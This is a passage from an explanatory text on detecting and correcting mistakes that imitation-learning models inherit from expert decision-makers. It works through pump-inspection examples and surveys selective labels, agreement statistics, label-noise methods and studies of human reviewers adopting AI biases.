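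**Written safety rules.** Some decisions have to satisfy a rule whatever the expert thinks, such as stopping completely at a stop sign. An engineer can turn the rule into a test that runs on every recorded decision. In the earlier example, 850 of 1,000 drivers rolled through the sign. A model that always rolls through matches the drivers 85 percent of the time and breaks the rule every time. The test is easy to run, but it needs facts from a source other than the model. If the car fails to detect the sign, a test that relies on the car's own detections will miss any violation. Rules also cover only some decisions and have exceptions, such as when a driver has to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. The people who wrote a rule may also have had the same wrong belief as the experts.

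In a simulation, the model and the expert face the same emergency, and the simulator calculates the results of each decision. Nobody gets hurt, and engineers can create emergencies that are missing from real records. Most of the work is in building the simulator and checking it against reality. If its builders took their assumptions from the same experts, it may also make the experts' mistakes look correct. For example, a chlorine simulation based on the railway expert's belief about how far the gas spreads will show a large leak as minor, just as she believes it to be.

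A simulator can be inaccurate and still test a decision correctly, as long as it ranks the options in the right order. Suppose it predicts that turning an aircraft left adds 9 miles to its route and turning it right adds 11. If it underestimates both by 3 miles, left is still the better choice. If it underestimates only the left turn by 3 miles, that turn really adds 12 miles and right is better, so the test will wrongly mark down a controller who turned right.

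Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, studied whether language models can tell these two situations apart. They built 29 pairs of problems about running the computers that serve a language model. In each pair, a deliberately altered simulator recommended the same design for two workloads, but the recommendation was right for only one of them. Always following the simulator would therefore score 50 percent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well as they did with the unaltered simulator. The other eleven models did worse, including GPT-6 Sol at 66 percent and Grok 4.7 at 67, and a model that identified the flaw could still choose the wrong design. (The researchers took the right answers from the unaltered simulator, so these too are simulated.)

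A list of the simulator's known weaknesses therefore offers little protection, at least if a language model has to judge which weaknesses matter. It is better to change each doubtful setting, rerun the test and see whether the expert's decision still looks like a mistake.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Later outcomes are often the most convincing standard, but the experts' decisions can determine which outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels. In bail cases, for example, a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would return for trial.

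*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In the plant, suppose shafts go to inspectors at random, so each inspector gets a similar mix. The most lenient inspector passes 900 of 1,000, and 45 of those fail within two years. A stricter one passes 800 of another 1,000, and 32 fail. The model ranks the lenient inspector's 900 passed shafts by risk, and the analyst removes the 100 riskiest. If 20 of those were among the failures, 25 failures remain among 800 shafts, compared with the stricter inspector's 32 at the same pass rate.

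The method works because it only removes shafts from a group whose outcomes are all known. It needs random or near-random assignment and a lenient inspector with many cases. It can't test the model at a pass rate above hers or on the 100 shafts she rejected. If she felt burrs that the camera can't see, the model might have passed some bad shafts that she rejected, and the estimate of 25 failures would be too low.

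For inherited errors, the biggest limitation is that even the lenient inspector may share the mistake. If she passes some polished shafts and they hold, the plant has evidence that the other inspectors were wrong to reject them, but if nobody passes any, there are no outcomes to compare. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which calls contraction a heuristic, describes earlier work that fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that cases decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. That assumption would count any wrong rejection the experts consistently make as correct.

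Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency between judges to compare bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. The algorithm learned from defendants' outcomes rather than by imitating judges, but the same comparison would work for an imitation model. In a simulation, the algorithm cut failures to appear in court (which the paper calls "crime") by up to about 25 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to about 42 percent with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation releases some people whom the judges jailed, so the size of the gain depends partly on estimates of what those people would have done, not only on the comparison between judges.

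Comparing the inspectors can also show whether the strict one is making mistakes. The lenient inspector passes 100 more shafts and has 13 more failures. If she passes every shaft the strict inspector would, 87 of the 100 extra shafts were fine. Whether the strict inspector was wrong to reject them depends on what a failure costs.

*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on such comparisons, states two conditions. Cases must go to decision-makers at random, and the choice of decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. Shift rotas often come close to meeting the first condition. The second fails if the lenient inspector also smooths small scratches before passing a shaft, because her shafts would then last longer for a reason unrelated to her verdicts.

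The figure of 87 also depends on the lenient inspector never rejecting a shaft that the strict one would pass. This is doubtful in practice, because one inspector may be lenient about scratches and strict about burrs, while another is the opposite. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider the condition particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison relies on who happened to decide each case. They also point out that the bail studies report a single failure rate where the data allow a range.

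### Estimating a new rule from old records

Many firms have years of records but no random assignment. Suppose a log contains 100 polished shafts with a 0.08 mm scratch. Inspectors passed 40 of them, one of which later failed, and scrapped the other 60. The plant is considering a rule that would pass all 100 and needs to estimate how many would fail.

The simplest estimate treats the 40 passed shafts as representative of all 100. Each then stands for 2.5 shafts, so the one failure counts as 2.5 failures in 100. This estimate assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the verdict and the outcome (missing at random) and that inspectors passed at least some shafts of every recorded kind (overlap). Under both assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a way to estimate how accurate and how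 fair any rule could be for two groups of people.

The first assumption is often wrong, since inspectors may have scrapped the shafts with burrs. Without it, the 60 scrapped shafts could all have been sound or all bad, so the new rule's failure rate is between 1 and 61 percent. Such a range is usually too wide to act on, but it can still help answer some questions. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that it is sometimes possible to find a replacement rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

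Rambachan and colleagues take a middle course. The analyst states how much worse the rejected cases could plausibly be than the accepted ones. Let $\pi$ be the share that inspectors passed, $\mu_1$ the failure rate among those, and $\delta$ the extra failure rate among the rest. The failure rate if every shaft passes is

$$\pi\mu_1 + (1-\pi)(\mu_1+\delta) = \mu_1 + (1-\pi)\,\delta.$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.4 and $\mu_1$ is 0.025. If the scrapped shafts would have failed at least as often as the passed ones, but at most 10 percentage points more often, the overall failure rate is between 2.5 and 8.5 percent.

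The formula also works in reverse. If the new rule makes sense as long as fewer than 5 percent of the shafts fail, it still makes sense until $\delta$ reaches about 4 points. People in the plant can debate whether the scrapped shafts were that much worse, and they can measure some if any are still in the scrap bin. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar analysis for a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences between people who received loans and people who didn't, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap to disappear.

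Even this approach assumes that inspectors passed some parts similar to the ones they scrapped. If they scrapped every shaft of a certain kind, old outcomes can't show that they were wrong. Someone has to measure the scrapped shafts or let a few of them through. Letting them through is reasonable if they go into garden pumps, but it is reckless if they go into a reactor.

### Shadow running

Before a model replaces a plant's inspectors, the plant can run it alongside them. The model receives the same live images and records a verdict on each shaft, but the verdict has no effect, and the inspectors never see it, so it cannot influence theirs. Any difference in performance therefore comes from the real lamp and camera and this month's shafts.

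Engineers who review such a trial will naturally start with the disagreements, which is a good way to find fitting errors but not inherited ones. If the proportions in the four-cell table hold for 10,000 shafts, inspector and model agree on 9,500 and are both wrong on 700 of those. Reviewing all 500 disagreements would find none of these shared mistakes, but a technician who measured 150 shafts drawn at random from the agreements would find about 11.

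The hospital's trials of its radiology tools were similar, except that its medical staff built their own sets of test cases, according to Warwick Business School. Such tests can show where the hospital's experts disagree with the people who labelled the training data. They can reveal a mistake that both groups make only if a biopsy or some other independent result is available.

Shadow running also misses the compounding errors described earlier, which arise in tasks where each action affects the next situation. A driving model in shadow mode might propose steering slightly too far left, but the human driver keeps the car in its lane, so the next image shows a well-placed car and the error never compounds. Testing for them requires a simulator or a closed track. Selective labels remain a problem too, because the recorded outcomes result from what the human did. If the driver brakes, nobody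 finds out whether the model's decision to continue would have caused a crash.

### How many cases to check

Independent checks are expensive, so the number matters. Suppose the model makes a certain mistake in 2 percent of cases. The chance that the mistake never appears among $n$ cases chosen at random is $0.98^n$, and for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, $n$ must satisfy

$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3.$$

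That means 149 cases, or about 150. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate.

Testing 149 cases is a minimum. Seeing a mistake once shows that it happens, but it could be a fluke, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it three times takes 313 cases. If the reference standard detects only four in five such mistakes, the number of cases needed to see one rises to 186. Even if 150 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be almost 2 percent, which would mean nearly 2,000 wrong verdicts a year in a plant that makes 100,000 shafts annually.

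Inherited errors tend to cluster in particular types of case, which can help a tester find them. Suppose polished shafts are 5 percent of production and the model wrongly rejects 40 percent of them, or 2 percent of all shafts. If the tester already suspects polished shafts, measuring six of them gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrongly rejected. If she doesn't know where to look, she can divide production into ten types and measure 15 shafts of each. The table compares this method with measuring 150 shafts chosen at random, when the model wrongly rejects 40 percent of one type.

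| That type's share of production | Chance of finding the mistake, 150 random shafts | Chance of finding the mistake, 15 of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | over 99.9% |

Testing extra examples of a type helps more when the type is rarer. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester must weight each type's error rate by its share of production. Suppose the model makes six mistakes among 15 polished shafts and none among the other 135 in the sample. Its error rate is 4 percent in the sample, but only 2 percent in production if polished shafts make up 5 percent of production. The tester must also choose the right types. If she sorts shafts by length but the errors depend on polish, this method is no better than random sampling.

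Sampling should also reflect the consequences of errors. Suppose 1 percent of shafts go into reactor pumps, where a wrong verdict costs 100,000 on average, compared with 500 elsewhere. If the error rate is 2 percent in both groups, the reactor shafts account for about two-thirds of the expected loss, yet a random sample of 150 shafts has a 22 percent chance of containing none of them. The plant would get the most precise estimate of total loss from 150 checks by checking about 100 reactor shafts and 50 others. Even then, a mistake that affects 2 percent of reactor shafts has a 13 percent chance of going unnoticed. A careful plant would check at least 149 reactor shafts, which reduces that chance to just under 5 percent.

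In driving and robotics, it is harder to tell in advance which moments matter. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) score each moment of a recorded task by how much a small change in the expert's action could increase the risk of failure. They train an opponent in simulation to find the most damaging small change at each moment. When a robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle.

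Ciftci and colleagues use these scores to choose and weight training data, but a tester could use them to decide which moments to check. The scores measure the harm from departing slightly from what the expert did, so they would be a better guide to fitting errors than to inherited ones. If the expert follows other cars at half the safe distance, small changes around that distance may make little difference on most days, and the moment can get a low score. To catch that kind of mistake, the tester should also include situations where the expert's whole approach could be wrong, and check them against the braking distance.

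## How can a model be tested when only expert opinion is available?

Sometimes nobody can establish the right answer before a system goes into use. Call workers at a child-abuse hotline, for example, have no instrument that measures danger to a child, and some outcomes take years to appear. Developers then have only the experts and their records. They can still learn a lot from how the experts' answers vary, though this variation reveals noise and individual bias much better than it reveals a mistake every expert makes.

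### Showing an expert the same case twice

Suppose the pump plant had no way to measure a scratch. It could still show an inspector 200 shafts, mix the same 200 into her work a few weeks later, and compare the two sets of verdicts. If she contradicts herself on 30 shafts, one verdict on each must be wrong, so at least 30 of her 400 verdicts (7.5 percent) are wrong, even though nobody knows which ones.

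The inspector's true error rate may be far higher than this test suggests, because the test misses any mistake she makes both times she sees the same shaft. If she rejects a certain kind of shaft with probability $p$, her two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the polished shafts that inspectors wrongly reject 60 percent of the time, her verdicts would differ 48 percent of the time. If she wrongly rejected them 95 percent of the time, her verdicts would differ only 9.5 percent of the time, and if she always rejected them, her verdicts would never differ.

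A high contradiction rate is also a warning about the model, because it points to closely split cases, where the majority effect can make the model always repeat a mistake that experts make often. Running the same test on the model reveals little, since a network that always picks its most likely verdict will give the same answer each time, whether right or wrong.

### Comparing experts on the same cases

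The plant can also give the same shafts to two inspectors. Suppose each rejects 100 of 1,000, and they agree on 50 of those rejections. They then agree on 900 shafts in total, which sounds impressive until one works out how often they would agree by luck. Two people who each rejected a random tenth of the shafts would agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

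$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

If the inspectors write down depths instead of verdicts, the plant can separate two kinds of error. Repeated readings by one inspector show her noise, and the gap between two inspectors' average readings on the same shafts shows how far their habits differ. In the earlier example, one inspector reads 0.02 mm too deep and another 0.02 mm too shallow, so their averages differ by 0.04 mm. But glare adds 0.03 mm to both averages, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Neither comparison can reveal the glare error, however many shafts the plant uses.

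### Estimating error rates without the answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each expert's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The analyst starts with a provisional answer for every case, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each expert departs from it, separately for each possible provisional answer. She then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the experts who now look more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method produces a table of error rates for each expert and a probability for each possible answer in every case.

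A simplified version with three inspectors shows where the information comes from. Assume that each is equally accurate on good and bad shafts, and that they err independently. If inspector $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, write $c_i = 2p_i - 1$. The rate $a_{ij}$ at which inspectors $i$ and $j$ agree then satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

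Suppose the first two inspectors agree on 74 percent of shafts, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The formula gives $c_1 = 0.8$, so the first inspector is right 90 percent of the time. The second is right 80 percent of the time and the third 70 percent. If the first inspector rejects a shaft and the other two pass it, the probability that the shaft is good is about 51 percent, assuming good and bad shafts are equally common.

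Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same rates of agreement, so the analyst has to assume that the inspectors are right more often than they are wrong.

The assumption that they err independently is a bigger problem. If glare makes all three give the same wrong verdict on a fifth of the shafts, and they are as accurate as before on the rest, their agreement rises to about 79, 73 and 70 percent.

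| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector | 91% | 72% |
| Second inspector | 85% | 64% |
| Third inspector | 78% | 56% |

The shared error lowers every inspector's accuracy but raises every estimate of it. Adding the imitation model as a fourth judge would not help, because it learned from the other three. It would agree with them on the glare too and probably get an excellent score.

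### Flagging improbable labels

Many logs contain only one verdict per case, so verdicts on the same case can't be compared. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) proposes a way to search such data for wrong labels. Developers split the log into, say, five parts, train a model on four and have it estimate probabilities for the fifth. They repeat this until every case has an estimate from a model that never saw its label. For each label, they then average the model's probability for that label over the cases that carry it. They flag a case when the model's probability for a different label reaches the average for that other label.

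Suppose the average probability of "pass" among shafts labelled "pass" is 0.85, and the average probability of "reject" among shafts labelled "reject" is 0.75. If the model gives a shaft labelled "reject" a 0.93 probability of "pass", the shaft goes on the list because 0.93 is above the 0.85 average. The method also estimates how many labels of each type are wrong. It is good at finding slips, such as an inspector pressing the wrong button, because they contradict the pattern in similar cases.

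The method can do harm when the pattern is wrong. If strong glare led inspectors to reject 95 of every 100 good polished shafts, the model would give all 100 a rejection probability of about 0.95. The method would then flag the five passes, which are the only correct labels in the group. Developers who automatically deleted or reversed flagged labels would remove the last evidence that such a shaft can be good. The theory behind the method assumes that labelling mistakes depend only on a case's true class, but here they also depend on whether the shaft is polished. A person should therefore look at the flagged cases before anyone changes their labels.

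### Changing a detail that should not matter

Another test changes one detail that has no bearing on the right answer and keeps the rest of the case the same. In the castings plant, an engineer could take 500 parts from the log, run the model on each with supplier A's name and then with supplier B's, and count the changes. If 25 parts go from unflagged to flagged when the name changes to B, and none goes the other way, the model is biased against B. At least 25 of its 1,000 decisions are also wrong, because each of those parts got two different answers and only one can be right. Collier ran this test on a single applicant at St George's by having an administrator change the sex and ethnicity on a form.

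The plant can give the inspectors the same pairs to find out whether they have the same bias. Each inspector should see only one version of a part, chosen at random, or see the second version long after the first. If the inspectors and the model both flag 5 percent more parts under B's name, inheritance is a likely explanation. If the name changes the model's answers but not the inspectors', the model's bias probably came from somewhere else.

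Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. Swapping the names would wrongly suggest that the model was biased if B really did supply worse castings and the other inputs didn't reveal it. The test can also miss a bias that works through another input, such as serial numbers that only B stamps on its parts.

Unlike the other tests so far, this one can detect a mistake that everybody makes. The plant could replace the lamp with a diffuse light and show the inspectors the same polished shafts again. Their rejections of shafts with a 0.08 mm scratch would fall from 60 to 30 percent. This would show that lighting affects their verdicts, without anyone having to measure the scratches. But somebody would first have to suspect the lamp, and the plant would still have to work out which light gives better verdicts.

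### Consistent decisions from many experts

In most workplace records, a single expert decides each case, and the experts see different mixes of cases. At the hotline, a call worker on night shifts may get different calls than a colleague who works weekdays. De-Arteaga and colleagues try to identify from such records where experts would agree, so that a model can learn from experts' decisions in those cases and from outcomes in the rest.

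The first step is to train a model to predict the call workers' decisions and pick out the cases where it gives the actual decision a probability above 95 percent. But a confident prediction might come from one person's habits. If one worker handled nearly all the night calls and dismissed every anonymous one, the model would confidently predict dismissal for anonymous night calls.

Influence functions help to detect this. They estimate how a prediction would change if each case that a particular expert decided counted slightly more in training, without actually retraining the model. For expert $h$, who decided $n_h$ cases, the influence on the prediction for case $x$ is

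$$I_h(x) = -\frac{1}{n_h}\,\nabla_\theta P(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in h} \nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

The sum measures how strongly the expert's own cases together push on the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$, which describes the curvature of the training loss, converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the remaining gradient converts that change into a change in the predicted probability.

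To check how the influence is spread, the researchers then rank the experts from most to least influential and calculate the average rank, weighted by influence. With four experts whose shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the result is 1.6, while equal shares would give 2.5. A low value means the prediction depends on very few people. They also check how much of the influence pushes towards the predicted decision. A case counts as consistent if the influence is widely spread and mostly pushes the same way, or if every expert's effect is negligible.

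The new training label is the expert's decision for consistent cases and the observed outcome for all others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried training one model on decisions and another on outcomes, then choosing between them case by case, but combining the labels worked better.

The real hotline records cover 46,544 calls to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome label was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. The researchers reserved two other outcomes for testing: whether the visiting social worker found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. A model trained only on removals predicted these two outcomes poorly. A model trained on call workers' decisions predicted them much better but was worse at predicting removals. The combined model predicted the two test outcomes considerably better than the removals model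 did, and predicted removals about as well.

This suggests that the call workers' consistent decisions contain useful knowledge. The evidence is weaker than a test against independent answers, because social workers decide what counts as substantiated and may share some of the call workers' beliefs. Substantiation outcomes also exist only for calls that the call workers chose to investigate.

### When every expert has the same bias

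De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. They used vital signs from real emergency-department patients and simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. They counted a patient as needing priority if the patient was later admitted to hospital, was in severe pain or was over 65, but the outcome label recorded only admission.

In one version, the experts wrongly turned away most of the younger patients without severe pain who would later be admitted, but were very accurate about everyone else. A model trained on their decisions had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing. The combined model scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone. Because the experts weren't consistent enough about the patients they misjudged, the method used outcomes for those patients and the experts' decisions for others.

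The researchers then gave the experts a bias against women. The table shows each model's AUC.

| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
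| All experts turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the last case, the method made the model much worse than one trained on outcomes alone. All 20 experts agreed, so their decisions passed every check and replaced outcomes that would have shown the error. With an 80 percent bias, the experts' decisions were too unpredictable to pass the 95 percent threshold. An ordinary clone can copy a mistake that experts make just over half the time, so the threshold offers real protection, but it fails when the bias is complete.

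Some harm also doesn't show up in the overall scores. On a separate measure of how accurately the models turned women away, the combined model scored 0.18 under the 80 percent bias, slightly below the outcomes model's 0.19. The combined model's score fell to 0.11 when every expert turned away every woman.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the rates at which each model selects women and men to look for warning signs of bias. Combining the labels lowered women's selection rate relative to men's by 59 percentage points in the last scenario, compared with 10 to 21 points in the others. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, because combining the labels properly would also change the rates if outcomes underestimated one group's needs and the experts knew it.

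### Five inspectors who miss the same defect

The experts don't have to be unanimous for agreement to mislead. Suppose five inspectors each miss a certain kind of defect 90 percent of the time, and their misses are independent. The chance that all five wrongly pass a defective part is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

and the chance that at least three do so is

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9^4)(0.1) + 10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) \approx 0.99.$$

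All the inspectors on the panel are wrong together on about 59 percent of these parts, and their majority vote is wrong on about 99 percent. Adding more inspectors of the same kind makes the vote even less accurate. A plant that checked a model against this vote would approve one that always misses the defect.

If inspectors miss defects independently, the overlap between their catches can be used to estimate the total number of defects. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 parts with the defect, and the inspectors never flag a sound part. Each inspector catches about 100, but any two of them have only about 10 catches in common. Since the second inspector caught a tenth of the parts the first one caught, she probably caught about a tenth of all the defects. Dividing her 100 catches by a tenth gives the correct total of 1,000. Ecologists use similar arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a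 lake. Dawid and Skene's method can also use this overlap, because it estimates separate error rates for good and bad parts.

The inspectors' records give no sign of missed defects if they all catch the same ones. If 100 of the cracks are easy to see and the other 900 are invisible to anyone using the plant's usual technique, each inspector catches the same 100, and the calculation gives a total of only 100 defects. The records would look identical if the other 900 parts were sound.

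### Separating errors from goals

The experts' records also leave open what they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which states her goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is

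$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible $R$ fits every possible $\pi$, because some planner always connects them. For instance, if an inspector rejects polished shafts with scratches deeper than 0.07 mm, three explanations fit her verdicts equally well. She may want to enforce the 0.10 mm limit but see each scratch as 0.03 mm deeper than it is. She may see accurately and want a stricter limit of 0.07 mm. Or she may want to pass bad shafts and scrap good ones, but consistently do the opposite of what she wants.

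More observation of an inspector doesn't settle whether her decisions reflect the standard she wants or an error. If she becomes more lenient under a new lamp, the obvious explanation is glare, but an observer could still claim that she wants a stricter limit whenever the old lamp is on. That claim sounds absurd only because we know something about inspectors and lamps that isn't in her record.

Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. They argue that one of the simplest descriptions is that the person wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, which takes little more than a list of her actions. A realistic description has to specify her goals and her particular biases, so it should be longer. An observer who preferred short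 explanations could therefore conclude that the inspector never makes a mistake. A description that gives her the opposite goals and a planner that reverses them is almost as short.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language that favours the realistic description. The basic impossibility result doesn't depend on the choice of language.

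Extra assumptions make the problem manageable. A common one is that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. This assumption works for noise but not for bias, because a system built on it will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Some researchers instead specify a bias in advance, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead, and estimate its strength together with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions a system could use.

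A written specification is an assumption of this kind, and often a good one. If the plant has told its inspectors to enforce a 0.10 mm limit, an inspector who applies a stricter one is making a mistake from the plant's point of view. The hotline's problem is harder because nobody can write down exactly how much risk to a child justifies an investigation.

### Reviewers who learn the model's mistakes

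Firms that are unsure of a model's decisions often have a person check them. But reviewers can adopt the model's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people performed a simulated medical task with advice from a biased AI. They made the same errors as the AI and kept making them after the advice stopped.

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 86 medical students. The students diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, by judging which colour was more common. Half the students got a recommendation with each of the first 60 images. The recommendations were right for 50 images and wrong for all ten in which 40 percent of the cells were dark. The other half worked alone. Both groups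 then judged 25 more images without advice.

| | Students who had AI advice | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40 percent dark images, with advice on for the first group | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40 percent dark images, after the advice stopped | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other images with a right answer, after the advice stopped | under 1% | 2% |
| Evenly split images judged the way the AI's error would suggest | 76% | 39% |

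The students could easily have spotted these errors, since those without advice almost never made them. Yet about three-quarters of the effect remained after the advice ended, and it spread to evenly split images the AI had never shown them. Students who made more of the errors also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so asking reviewers how useful a model is won't reveal the problem.

The task was artificial, students received no feedback on their answers, and the second phase immediately followed the first. Real doctors would know more about the disease and would sometimes learn they were wrong. Even so, the result is a good reason not to test a model using reviewers who have worked with it. On 100 images of this kind, the advised students would confirm about 26 of the model's mistakes, while new reviewers would confirm about one.

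### How carefully managers check

Reviewers may also check less. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a firm describes an AI system affects how managers review its work. They gave human-resources and finance managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to check them. Some managers were told that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

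Describing the AI as an "employee" rather than a "tool" made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome among all 813 managers in the analysis. The widely reported effect comes from managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, who made up 23 percent of the 1,261 people in the initial survey. In that group, review accuracy was 16 percent lower for the "AI employee", falling by about 0.07 from an F1 score of 0.44. The F1 score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. With the "AI employee", these managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less responsibility and were 22 points more likely to request another review.

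In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that people who use a spreadsheet feel responsible for its mistakes, but might start blaming the spreadsheet if they called it Steve. The shift in responsibility fits that explanation. Asking for another review could be sensible, but it doesn't help if the next manager also asks for one.

The result needs replication. If the 23 percent share also held among those who finished the experiment, only about 60 managers for each description worked at firms with AI agents on their charts. The researchers didn't randomly assign managers to these firms, so those managers may have differed in other ways, although company size, industry and AI use did not reproduce the pattern. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18 percent fewer errors found without saying that the figure applies only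 to this group, which makes the effect sound much more general than it was.

Even when managers thought they were checking a tool's output, their average F1 score was only 0.48, where a perfect score is 1. This less publicised figure may matter more. Time pressure probably contributed, but reviewers in firms work under time pressure too. A careful reviewer could also have found the deliberate errors. Careful checking helps much less with an inherited error, because the reviewer may share the mistaken belief that produced it.

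### Blinded review and outside reviewers

A firm can keep the model's answer from influencing a reviewer by hiding it until she has recorded her own. It should also hide her colleagues' verdicts. With blinding, inspectors would again pass 40 percent of good shafts with a 0.08 mm scratch, rather than 27 percent. They would still reject the other 60 percent, because hiding the model's answer doesn't remove the glare. The medical students' results suggest that inspectors who had already worked with the model for months might reject even more.

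Reviewers from outside the group are more likely to find a shared mistake. Suppose the five insiders each miss a certain kind of defect 90 percent of the time. Together they find only 41 percent of these defects, even if the plant acts on any single flag, whereas one outside inspector trained in a different technique finds 50 percent. The outsider can be less accurate than the insiders overall and still be useful, if her mistakes differ from theirs.

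A disagreement between the outsider and the insiders doesn't show who is right. They may follow different standards, like the radiologists with different bone-age atlases. The plant should ask both sides to write down their reasons before they discuss the case, since discussion can lead the outsider to adopt the insiders' error. It can then independently check as many of the disputed cases as it can afford, even if that means cutting up only a handful of parts.

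Experts from another workplace can make the same errors as the experts a model imitates. Radiologists from a different hospital, for example, would probably have graded the arthritic knees by the same standard scale and left out the same signs of pain.

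## What can be done about an inherited error before the system is used?

Sometimes the easiest remedy is to correct the experts first. If the pump plant discovers that glare makes its inspectors scrap good polished shafts, it can change the lamp, collect their verdicts for a few months and train the model on those. The old verdicts on polished shafts are then of little use, but nobody has to guess which were wrong.

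Developers often can't get better judgments from the experts, because the experts have retired, the cases are too rare, or the error comes from a belief that nobody can talk them out of. The developers can then correct the labels, remove the bad ones or give them less weight, add a fixed rule, send certain cases to people, or decide not to use the system. Any of these can also discard something the experts knew that isn't in the log of their decisions.

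### Correcting the labels

Suppose the log holds photographs of 1,050 polished shafts, each with a 0.08 mm scratch. 1,000 of the shafts are good, and the other 50 have burrs that the inspectors can feel with a fingertip but that don't show in the photographs. The inspectors rejected all 50, along with 600 of the good ones. A model trained on these verdicts rejects all 1,050, because most of the verdicts are rejections. An engineer who knows that a 0.08 mm scratch is within the limit then changes every label to "pass". The retrained model passes all 1,050, including the 50 with burrs.

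The plant now scraps 1,000 fewer good shafts but lets 50 bad ones into the field. If a bad shaft costs more than 20 times as much as a scrapped one, the plant was better off with the uncorrected model. The engineer should have asked the inspectors for their reasons and examined some rejected shafts for faults other than scratches. Even then, better labels would not be enough, because the burr doesn't show in the photographs and the plant would need another sensor to detect it.

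When the expert's decision is a movement rather than a single label, it may be possible to repair the movement. *Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a simulated robot that catches thrown objects. The teacher was another trained policy, not a person. When the teacher failed, the researchers varied the arm's motion in the short interval before contact and simulated each variation to the end. They kept a repair only if the robot caught the object softly and held on to it, and if the catch usually still worked despite the kind of errors a student would make. They report that a student trained on the results caught more objects than its teacher, and more gently. This works because the simulator can show whether a catch succeeded without relying on the teacher.

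### Giving less weight to weaker experts

If nobody knows the right labels, the simplest step is to delete the suspect ones. The plant could drop every polished shaft from the training data. But the model would still have to judge polished shafts in production, using what it had learned from dull steel. The camera is under the same lamp as the inspectors, so it may photograph the same glare, and the model may scrap good shafts even though its training data no longer includes examples of inspectors doing so.

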